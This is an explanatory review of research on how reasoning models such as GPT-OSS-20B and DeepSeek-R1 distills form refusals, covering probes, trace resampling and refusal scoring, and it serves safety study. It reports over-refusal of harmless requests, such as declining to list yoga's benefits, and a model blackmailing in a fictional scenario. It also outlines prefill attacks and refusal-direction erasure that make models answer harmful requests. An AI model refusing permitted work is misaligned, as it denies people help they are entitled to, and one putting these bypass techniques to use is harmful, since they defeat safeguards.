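# When Reasoning Models Decide to Refuse: Evidence from Their Chains of Thought

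## How a reasoning model gets from a request to a refusal

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long passage of thinking before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples, and the extra writing helps most clearly in mathematics and programming. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, as they did with earlier chat models. A chat model without a thinking stage has to decide whether to refuse by the first words of its reply, but a reasoning model may write a page or more of thinking first. Researchers have begun to ask where in that thinking the decision to refuse forms.

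The answer matters in practice. If the thinking does the deciding, developers can improve the decisions by improving the thinking, and someone who reads it can watch a decision form. If the outcome is fixed before the first word, the visible deliberation is closer to an explanation written afterwards. ("Decide" is shorthand throughout for whatever process in the model fixes the outcome. It implies nothing about experience or intent.)

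### One generation, step by step

Someone might ask a model how to unlock her brother's phone while he is asleep. Before the model processes this request, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models read and write. Before writing anything, the model processes the whole prompt, including the template, and computes hidden states at every token. These are long lists of numbers from which it eventually predicts the next token.

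The model then generates the thinking trace one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. It closes the trace with an end-of-thinking marker and writes the final response for the user. Many open models put the thinking between a pair of tags, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes named channels, "analysis" for the thinking and "final" for the answer. With channels, the switch from "analysis" to "final" marks the end of the thinking, as a closing tag does.

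That leaves four places where a refusal could form. The first is the end of the prompt, over the last template tokens, before the model starts thinking. The second is the opening sentences of the trace, where the model restates the request and may already judge it. The third is later in the trace, through something like weighing reasons. The fourth is the switch to the final response, in which case the answer might contradict the decision the trace was leaning toward.

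The template tokens are a sensible place to search because the model has read the full request by then and is about to write. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when such tokens are reinserted partway through an answer, the hidden states there separate harmful from harmless content far more clearly than the hidden state at the last word of the answer does. The first visible word is much less informative. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two reasoning models and found that the vast majority opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse.

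### What chat models had suggested

Two findings from 2024, both about chat models without thinking, shaped the study of how reasoning models refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models. At each token of a harmful answer, the researchers measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how the models began their answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful test requests. The opening also strongly affected whether the rest of the answer was harmful. When the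 researchers supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as a prefill (text placed at the start of a response, which the model must continue), the Llama-2 base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they prefilled a safety-trained model with the start of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the prefill grew longer. They named this pattern shallow safety alignment.

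Two papers offer explanations for why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that even the base model can finish a refusal once it has begun. The later tokens are already likely, so they leave little error to learn from, and the updates concentrate on the first few. Their proof assumes near-certainty about each later token, but the probabilities they measured in two Llama models were closer to one half, so the theorem describes an idealised case. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on how early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive more of the training signal. Neither explanation implies that safety training must be shallow, and *SAVeR²* (2026), a safety training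 method built on reasoning, reports a difference from the base model that stays high across token positions. Both explanations are also harder to apply to reasoning models, because their first tokens belong to the trace and "I cannot" may appear only much later.

The other finding concerned hidden states. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the template tokens after harmful instructions, did the same for harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other to get a "refusal direction". Erasing this direction from the hidden states made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds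 that yoga could be dangerous. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, later computed directions for eleven categories of refusal. Many of these differed substantially, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusals.

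Both 2024 findings place the decision in the narrow gap between the end of the prompt and the first words of the response. In a reasoning model, the whole reasoning trace falls in that gap, so the findings would not necessarily carry over.

They might carry over to only some reasoning models, since the models learned to reason in different ways. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) describes how four models that recur in this research were trained. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are distilled models, which learned by imitating about 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B learned from a larger Qwen3 model in a similar way. The larger models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results instead of giving it text to copy. GPT-OSS-20B was also trained with reinforcement learning,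 combined with deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to recall and apply written safety rules in its thinking. DeepSeek-R1's training included a stage with a dedicated safety reward, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for its two distilled models, which copied refusals without being rewarded for them.

### Three meanings of "the model has decided"

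Researchers use at least three kinds of evidence for the claim that a model has decided, and they do not always agree.

One claim is that a model's hidden states can be used to predict whether it will refuse. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, on hidden states from many requests and checks how well it predicts which ones will end in refusal. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain information about the outcome, but not that the model uses that information.

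Another is that the outcome is stable. Researchers measure this by resampling, in which they fix the text up to some point, generate the rest many times and count the refusals. In a simple example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, a request produces two traces, and every response generated after the first scores 0 for compliance while every response after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0 within each trace but 0.5 when all the responses are pooled, so the choice of trace accounts for all the variation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) uses a related quantity, 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of continuations that refuse. It is 0 when all the continuations agree and 1 when they split evenly; if seven out of eight refuse, it is about 0.44.

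Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a stable refusal can arise in two ways. When a request ends in refusal every time, the outcome may have been settled before the model began thinking, or the model may reach the same verdict afresh during each trace. Resampling from the prompt alone gives the same result in both cases.

The last kind of evidence is causal. Researchers change a sentence of the trace, or a direction in the hidden states as in the refusal-direction experiments, and check whether the outcome changes. This is the most direct test of what that sentence or direction does, but a clumsy edit can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, and the result is then weak evidence about ordinary refusals.

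The request about the brother's phone illustrates how an outcome can be readable before it is stable, and how the sentence that states a refusal may have no effect on it (the numbers are made up). At the last template token, a probe that works well across thousands of requests gives this one a high refusal score. Of ten traces generated from that point, six end in refusals and four in instructions, so the outcome is readable to a degree but far from stable. In one of the six refusals, the opening sentence describes the request as getting into someone else's phone. When the model regenerates everything after that sentence, it refuses ten times out of ten. Several sentences later the trace reads "This would invade his privacy, so I should decline." If that sentence is removed and the model continues from there, it still refuses every time, even though most readers would call the sentence the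 moment of decision. By then the outcome is both readable and stable. Rewriting the opening sentence, however, turns most of the endings into compliance.

Readable signals may also reflect something other than a decision. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical language models, found signs of concern about safety during the reading of the prompt for 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse, and for none of 20 harmless ones. But the same signs were present for six harmful requests that the model answered, and signs of refusal itself were largely absent until the model started writing. The samples are small, but they are enough to show that registering a request as unsafe and refusing it can be separate events.

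### Scoring a refusal

All of these experiments need a label for the final response. The easiest method is to search it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count anything without one as compliance, but this is badly misleading. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 responses and found that phrase matching overstated the success of attacks by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report that one translation-based attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching, but only 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for useful content. On one of the models tested, most of the responses they reviewed had simply translated the request back into English.

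StrongREJECT, the evaluator that Souly and colleagues built, asks a language model whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is then

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response that does not refuse, with ratings of 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. In the experience of Yamaguchi and colleagues, a score of 0 is a flat refusal, 0.25 a deflection, 0.5 a hedged and partial answer, and 1 full compliance. Their grader was GPT-OSS-20B, which is also one of the four models they study. They checked it against the standard grader on 200 responses and found only a small divergence.

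Ri and colleagues instead have four guard models, classifiers built to label unsafe content and refusals, each judge the response. Where the analysis needs a yes-or-no label, a response counts as a refusal if at least three of the four label it a refusal, and a two-two tie counts as compliance. This method and StrongREJECT can disagree about the same response. The guard models may well label a vague answer that never says no as compliance, while StrongREJECT scores it close to zero because it is unhelpful. Both methods evaluate only the final response, so a trace full of harmful detail followed by a polite apology still counts as a refusal.

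From these labels come two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, whether or not the request involves any special trick. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero and would be useless, which is why neither figure means much alone. The four models that Ri and colleagues tested, without any added defences, make the point:

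| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% |

The researchers chose harmful requests that are hard to catch, most of them written in the style of jailbreaks, and harmless requests that tend to set off false alarms, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. Still, the models' ranking by attack success is the exact reverse of their ranking by over-refusal. GPT-OSS-20B looks by far the safest of the four on attack success alone, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Steering produces the same tradeoff within a single model. When Joad and colleagues strengthened any of their refusal directions, refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rose. A fall in attack success could therefore mean that a model has become better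 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only that it now refuses more of everything, so the over-refusal rate is needed to tell which.

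## What hidden states reveal before the first word of thinking

If a refusal forms while the model is still processing the prompt, the hidden states should show it before any thinking appears. Ri and colleagues tested this in the four models in the table above, using a simple probe that predicted most outcomes from a single hidden state at the start of the trace. A year earlier, researchers at Brown University ran a similar test on other models and found only a weak signal that early. Part of the difference comes from how the two groups built and scored their probes, and neither result shows by itself that a model has decided.

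### A probe on the first thinking token

Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak and 500 came from FORTRESS, where experts wrote them about weapons, political violence and crime. The 2,885 benign prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot. For some finer analyses, the researchers added two more over-refusal benchmarks, bringing the benign total to 6,750. Each model could think for up to 16,384 tokens, and fewer than 1% of traces reached that limit. The four guard models then labelled the final responses.

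For each prompt, the researchers took the hidden state at the first thinking token and compressed it to 100 numbers, one for each of the 100 directions along which the states varied most. They then fitted a logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the compressed hidden state, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* to match the known outcomes. The data was split into five parts, and each part was scored by a probe trained on the other four, so no probe was tested on its own training examples.

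Across the four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was about 88%. (The ICML conference listing for Ri and colleagues' presentation gives slightly different figures of at least 0.85 and about 90%.) A control classifier that received only the first word performed close to chance, as expected if nearly every trace opens with "Okay", so the probe was detecting information that a reader of the trace could not yet see.

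An accuracy of 88% is less impressive when refusals are rare, and Qwen3-8B refused only about 9% of these prompts. If a probe correctly classified 88% of refusals and 88% of compliances, then among 1,000 responses it would flag about 82 of the 93 refusals, but also about 109 responses that complied. More than half of its refusal predictions would be wrong.

Pooling the harmful and benign prompts also lets a probe beat chance just by telling the two pools apart. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, refused 73.5% of the harmful prompts and 44.9% of the benign ones. Based on the published refusal rates, a classifier given only the pool would reach an AUROC of roughly 0.55 to 0.65, depending on the model. One given the source benchmark would reach about 0.60 to 0.71, because refusal rates also differ a lot within each pool. (GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts but only 3% of those from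 CoCoNot.) The actual probe scored much higher than either, so it must also have been separating prompts within a benchmark. Still, the pooled scores differ from those within the harmful or the benign pool, and the within-pool scores are better evidence about the decision to refuse, because a probe can't get them just by detecting that a request is harmful.

### The signal before and after the first token

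A probe trained at one position gives no picture of how the signal develops. For that, Ri and colleagues used a Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the scatter inside them. At each position *t* they grouped the hidden states by how the response would end and computed, in essence,

*J*(*t*) = ‖μ_refuse(*t*) − μ_comply(*t*)‖² / tr Σ_W(*t*)

The numerator is the squared distance between the average hidden states of the refusals and the compliances. The denominator is the within-group variance summed over all coordinates. Before computing the ratio, the researchers rescaled every coordinate to the same overall variance so that a few large coordinates could not dominate it. A high *J* means the two groups are far apart relative to their spread.

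The signal rises at the end of prompt processing and is already high when thinking begins. It drops through the middle of the trace and recovers just before the final response. Five other models had the same dip, including the larger Qwen3-32B, a version of Phi-4-Reasoning with more reinforcement learning, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The valley shows that the outcome accounts for a smaller share of the variation in hidden states mid-trace, not necessarily that the outcome becomes uncertain and is then settled again. *J* adds up all the coordinates, most of which have little to do with refusal. If the two groups differed sharply along one coordinate out of 4,000 and not at all along the others, *J* would be close to zero, although a probe that used that coordinate would almost never be wrong. Mid-trace hidden states also have to carry whatever the model is writing about, and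 it may be discussing the law in one trace and drafting an outline in another. This variation would lower *J* even if the information about the outcome were intact.

The rise at the end of the prompt is easier to interpret because it fits what earlier work on chat models found at the same template tokens. It suggests that whatever the probe detects on the first thinking token was largely present before the model began to write.

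### A weaker early signal at Brown

The earlier study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), used three sizes of s1.1 and the two distilled models that Yamaguchi and colleagues also studied. All five models are open. The s1.1 models had learned to reason from only 1,000 science and mathematics traces written by DeepSeek-R1. All the prompts were harmful. The main set was StrongREJECT's 313 requests, and two other benchmarks served as checks.

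They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer from that point, and labelled the answer safe or unsafe. With traces capped at 500 tokens, this gave about 10,000 examples from the 313 requests. They again used a logistic probe, this time on the hidden state at the end of the latest sentence.

Their first question was whether the probe could do better than someone reading the trace. They measured this by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted refusals that were real) with recall (the share of real refusals that the probe caught):

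F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale of 0 to 100, the probe scored 69.1 for s1.1-7B on the StrongREJECT requests. GPT-4.1-nano, given the text, scored 52.1. A smaller language model fine-tuned on the same task scored 43.6, and StrongREJECT's own harmfulness evaluator, applied to the trace instead of the response, scored 51.8. The text classifiers did slightly worse on longer traces, while the probe stayed at around 70.

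Human readers did no better than the language models. Seven computer science graduate students judged 60 traces, and some of the students saw 100 labelled examples first. Those who saw the examples averaged an F1 of 52 and the others averaged 57, a difference well within the noise for so few people. In interviews, several said that the traces rarely contained a definite signal. Some had relied on the length of the trace or on words like "illegal", but neither was reliable. One trace contained a statement that the request was illegal and a conclusion that the model should not answer, but the response still gave instructions.

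The probe's lead was smaller on some models. On the distilled Llama model, it had the best F1, at 58.0 against 52.4 for the best text method. But the text method scored higher on the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on choosing a cutoff, at 61.1 against 54.2. The two were nearly level on that measure for the distilled Qwen model and s1.1-14B. The hidden states clearly contained more usable information than the text in the 7B and 32B versions of s1.1, but this is less certain for the other three models.

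Chan and colleagues then tested how early in the trace the prediction worked. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose roughly linearly from about 50 with none of the trace observed to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They considered the prediction reliable once about half the trace had been observed. In the two distilled models, F1 levelled off.

These figures come from probes trained to predict the answer that would follow immediately. The researchers then applied them earlier in the trace to predict the eventual answer. They also trained a separate probe for each combination of sentences seen and sentences still to come. After five sentences or fewer, these separate probes scored only 35 to 40 for distant outcomes, and after 30 to 40 sentences they scored 50 to 60 for an answer 50 sentences away. Surprisingly, the first set of probes did better, although they weren't trained to predict later answers. Chan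 and colleagues suggest this is because the model's stance is largely settled early and later sentences mostly elaborate on it. A more mundane explanation is that the first set had more training data, because it could learn from every cut in every trace, while each separate probe probably had about one example per request.

### Why the two results differ

The two sets of scores look further apart than they are because F1 and AUROC are on different scales. About 27% of the s1.1-7B answers to StrongREJECT were safe, so the study's baseline, which guesses "safe" at random 27% of the time, has an F1 of 27. That baseline is lenient, because labeling every answer safe would catch every refusal and score about 43, which is only a little below an F1 of 50.

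If a probe is equally accurate on refusals and compliances, and 27% of answers are refusals, an F1 of 50 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65%, and an F1 of 75 to 80 corresponds to about 85% to 88%. By this rough estimate, the Brown probes needed the whole trace to match the accuracy that the probes of Ri and colleagues reached at the first token. The choice of metric therefore explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

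More of the difference may come from how each group trained its probes. The figure of 50 comes from a probe that was trained on the ends of sentences within traces but tested at the end of the prompt, before the trace began. If the model represents the likely outcome differently there, the probe would miss it. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on the same position they tested. They also trained it on more than 5,000 distinct prompts, compared with 313 for the first probe.

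The models differ too. Chan and colleagues note that theirs started from safety-trained chat models and then learned to reason from mathematical data, without further safety training. Up to 75% of the examples ended in unsafe answers. That process may have weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, leaving less for a probe to find before the trace begins. But this can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears in both studies, and Ri and colleagues found its two outcomes well separated at the start. Qwen3-8B also complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, so a model can be permissive and still have a readable signal.

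The task at Brown was also harder because it used only harmful prompts. Detecting that a request is harmful doesn't help a probe there, so it has to identify what separates the requests the model answers from those it refuses.

Finally, some outcomes may not be predictable at that point by any method. In the made-up example of the brother's phone, six of ten traces from the same prompt ended in refusal. The hidden state at the last template token is identical for all ten, so even the best probe would make the same prediction each time and get four wrong. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that small differences in the opening sentence can determine the outcome in distilled models, and s1.1 was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. In models like these, a probe might perform poorly at the start because the outcome is not yet settled. Ri and colleagues, by contrast, found little variation among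 continuations in their four models once the beginning of the trace was fixed.

### From readable to decided

Even if the higher figures are right, and the first hidden state predicts nearly nine outcomes in ten, that doesn't show that the model has decided by then. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* describes the first token as strongly encoding a refusal or compliance decision, but the word "decision" goes beyond what a probe can establish.

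Probes can predict outcomes that a model doesn't choose. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on hidden states from before the first word of an answer predicted whether a model would solve a problem, with an AUROC above 0.7 for several models. The hidden states contain information about how difficult the problem is for that model, and difficulty predicts failure even though the model hasn't chosen to fail. The probes became less reliable as the models reasoned for longer, as one would expect if the outcome depends partly on the reasoning itself.

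For refusals, the equivalent of difficulty is how harmful the request looks. A model could encode this while processing the prompt, start thinking without having decided whether to refuse, and reach the obvious decision every time by reasoning. The probe would then predict the outcome just as well as if the model had decided in advance. A person could also predict many of the outcomes from the requests alone, so a classifier trained on the wording of the prompts is a more demanding comparison than one that gets only the word "Okay".

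Some evidence suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared chat models' hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few template tokens after the instruction. They formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster its mistakes were closer to. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to the answered harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused shifted the opposite way. The hidden states seemed to reflect harmfulness at the first position and the model's coming behaviour at the second.

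The template tokens after the instruction also appear to affect behaviour. When the researchers removed them, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues report in their conference slides that the two signals also point in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Pushing a model along either direction can make it refuse, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now took the request to be harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". *HARC* (2026), a later safety-training proposal, also treats the two directions as separable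 and tries to couple them more tightly.

The meaning of the refusal direction is less clear. A reader of the forum post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal, and left open whether models represent the broader idea of declining. This makes the result harder to extend to reasoning models. They write a whole trace between the template and the answer, so a signal for producing refusal words has little immediate use at the end of the template.

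Still, the distinction helps in interpreting the first-token probe. The probe uses the hidden state just after the template, where the chat models' states reflected behaviour more than harmfulness, which suggests that it detects something close to an intention to refuse. Its predictions within the benign pool also support this, because all the refusals there are mistakes, and a probe that detected only whether a request was truly harmful could not predict which harmless requests the model would refuse. But the probe might instead detect how harmful a request *appears* to the model, which would also predict mistaken refusals very well. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the clustering test on reasoning models, or finding requests that a model considers equally harmful but treats differently.

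The distinction may also help explain the weaker results at Brown. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. If training on mathematics also leaves the signal largely unchanged, the s1.1 models may still have had it at the end of the prompt, but with little connection to whether they refused. Nobody has tested this directly.

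Even if the model has reached a verdict by the first token, that isn't necessarily a fault. It doesn't need long deliberation to refuse help with an obvious crime or to answer a harmless question about killing a frozen computer process. Ri and colleagues cite work on ordinary reasoning tasks in which the final answer could often be predicted from the first few tokens for easy questions, but much less often for hard ones. They chose difficult prompts, but a jailbreak can be difficult only because its harmful intent is disguised, and the right decision may be clear once that intent is recognized. An early verdict is more worrying when it is wrong, or when the right decision depends on a detail the model would detect only by reasoning about the request. A single AUROC over thousands of prompts doesn't separate these cases from those where an early verdict is fine.

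Probes can also learn features specific to one dataset. In *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, one person's small test on five open models, deception probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on unseen examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 on other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. This is weak evidence about refusal, because the test was small and the probes targeted deception. But Ri and colleagues used random splits, which put examples from every benchmark in both the training and the test data, so their scores don't measure how well a probe would do on an unfamiliar kind of request.

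For all these reasons, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats probe results as evidence only of when an outcome becomes predictable, unless a successful causal experiment supports them. It takes this position even though it argues that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states. Chan and colleagues likewise say that their result could be a correlation without a causal role. Even a strong signal may not last through the trace. Ri and colleagues cite a study of poorly aligned models in which refusal scores stayed high through most of the thinking, then fell sharply just before the response.

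In the causal experiments so far, the written trace also affects whether a model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the trace greatly reduces the variation in whether a model refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, concluded from steering experiments that hidden states and written reasoning jointly encode refusal. A high score at the first token is compatible with both findings if the model usually writes the trace that its starting state makes likely.

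## How the opening sentences settle the outcome

All the traces for one prompt start from the same hidden state, so any difference in how they end must come from the words the model sampled along the way. Researchers can measure how much those words matter, and how early, by generating and comparing many traces and answers. In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence sometimes settles the outcome. It is less clear how common this is or whether it holds for other kinds of model, partly because the most detailed experiments used only prompts that the model answers inconsistently.

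### Fixing the whole trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues first tested the trace as a whole. They drew 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For this test they added another 500 borderline prompts, because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of the original prompts that there was little variation to study. Each of the four models generated five traces per prompt and five responses per trace. StrongREJECT scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

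For each prompt, the researchers compared the standard deviation of all the scores with the standard deviation among responses that shared a trace. In the earlier example of two opposite traces, five scores of 0 and five of 1 have an average of 0.5, and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.5, against 0 within each trace. If each trace had instead produced a mixture of refusals and answers, the spread within traces would have been nearly as large as the pooled spread. The general rule concerns variance, the square of the standard deviation:

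total variance = average variance within traces + variance of the trace averages

In the example this is 0.25 = 0 + 0.25, so all the variation comes from which trace the model wrote. The averages over all the prompts were less clear-cut:

| Model | Average score | Spread across all responses | Spread within a trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
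| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this reduction comes from averaging standard deviations over small groups. Suppose five traces produce five responses each, and 24 of the 25 responses are refusals. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.20. Four of the traces have no spread and the fifth has a spread of 0.4, so the average within traces is 0.08. The spread falls by more than half, even though a single stray answer is no evidence that the trace matters. The averages for the three smaller models may therefore overstate the effect of the trace. The fall in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

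Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model wrote five traces, and the researchers sampled ten responses from each. Three traces led to refusal in all ten responses, and the other two led to full compliance in all ten. If the trace made no difference and every response had a 40% chance of complying, all five traces would give unanimous results about once in a hundred billion tries. GPT-OSS-20B also had a prompt with three traces that always led to refusal and two that always led to compliance, so the trace clearly determined the outcome on both prompts.

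But a whole trace includes its last sentence, where the model may state outright that it must refuse. Even a refusal that reliably follows that sentence doesn't show whether the outcome was settled there or fifty sentences earlier.

### Cutting the trace at every sentence

To find the point where outcomes diverge, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had developed for mathematics. Bogdan and colleagues took a finished trace, cut it just before a given sentence, and had the model generate the rest 100 times. They did the same with the sentence left in, then compared the final answers:

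importance(*S*) = KL[ *p*(answer | the model writes something different from *S*) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*) ]

When the researchers removed a sentence, the model often wrote the same thing again in other words, which couldn't show whether the original sentence affected the outcome. So they kept only replacements that differed enough in meaning from the original, which they judged by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences.

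An older approach, which interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, can miss a sentence that changes the answer. In one mathematics trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20 (five digits at four bits each) until its thirteenth sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first. That conversion led it to the right answer, 19. When the model could continue freely, its accuracy jumped at that sentence, but an immediate answer there would still have been wrong because the model had not done the conversion yet. Across 20 traces, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

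For refusals, Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced accuracy with the StrongREJECT score. They chose 32 prompts with highly variable outcomes and generated ten continuations from each cut. These numbers are small because resampling takes a lot of compute. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, which trains probes to predict the important sentences from hidden states, estimates that resampling takes hundreds of generations per prompt. At ten per cut, a 30-sentence trace needs 300. Ten continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of refusal is one half, the measured rate will typically be off by about 0.16, so a small change from one sentence to the next may be noise.

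Two of the models still differed, in broad terms, in how early the outcome was settled. On some of these prompts, what the distilled Llama model wrote after its first sentence made little difference to whether it refused. In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal rate changed more gradually over the trace. This fits the way GPT-OSS-20B tends to write about such requests. In one published trace, it cites a category from its safety policy, matches the request to it, and only then concludes that it must refuse. A different sentence at any of several points in such a trace could lead to a different outcome.

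### Openings that differ by a few words

If one sentence can settle the outcome, supplying that sentence should reproduce it. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from the distilled Llama model's traces and had the model continue each one 15 times. Most of the openings restate the request, and many differ by only a few words.

The paper's appendix lists 23 such openings for five requests. Nine led to a refusal every time. Seven had average scores above 0.8, which means the model nearly always complied, and the other seven averaged between 0.11 and 0.77. For a request to create a hoax website, for example, two openings always led to refusal, and two others that restated the request averaged 0.60 and 0.77.

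All nine openings that always led to refusal refer to a user, a request or a query, as though the model were looking at the task from outside. Only one of the other 14 does, and it has the lowest score among them. In most of the remaining 13, the model takes up the task as its own problem. Two possible explanations fit these results. The DeepSeek-R1 traces in the training data may have tended to open with a reference to the user or request when they ended in refusal, so that the smaller model learned the opening and the ending as one pattern. Or mentioning the user may lead more naturally to a sentence about why the user wants this.

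The abstract's claim that small differences in the opening sentence "can fully determine" the decision is fair for the openings at the extremes, though even there, 15 refusals out of 15 are compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 18%. Nearly a third of the listed openings did not settle the outcome, even on these prompts.

The researchers then gave the same openings to the distilled Qwen model. Of the nine openings that always led the Llama model to refuse, eight had average scores of 0.07 or less in the Qwen model, and the ninth scored 0.33. The seven openings that almost always led the Llama model to comply all scored at least 0.88. Across the 23 openings, the two models' averages have a correlation of about 0.95. The models differed most clearly on the seven openings in the middle group, where the Qwen model complied more often on six.

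Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the pattern carries over because both models imitate DeepSeek-R1, though they note that they did not test this directly. They moved openings only from Llama to Qwen and did not try them on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Testing a model with a different teacher would be even more useful, because any language model might be more likely to carry out a task after a sentence in which it takes up the task. If so, the openings would transfer because of what they mean, and the shared teacher would matter little.

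The strength of the transfer is somewhat surprising given other work. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage models from blackmail in a fictional scenario by inserting sentences into their reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model or trace changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. Sentences with similar meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored the handwritten or borrowed sentences, or soon wrote something that overrode them.

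The borrowed openings may have worked because the Qwen model could easily have written them itself, since both distilled models learned to write like DeepSeek-R1. There is also no earlier reasoning to contradict at the start of a trace, which may have helped.

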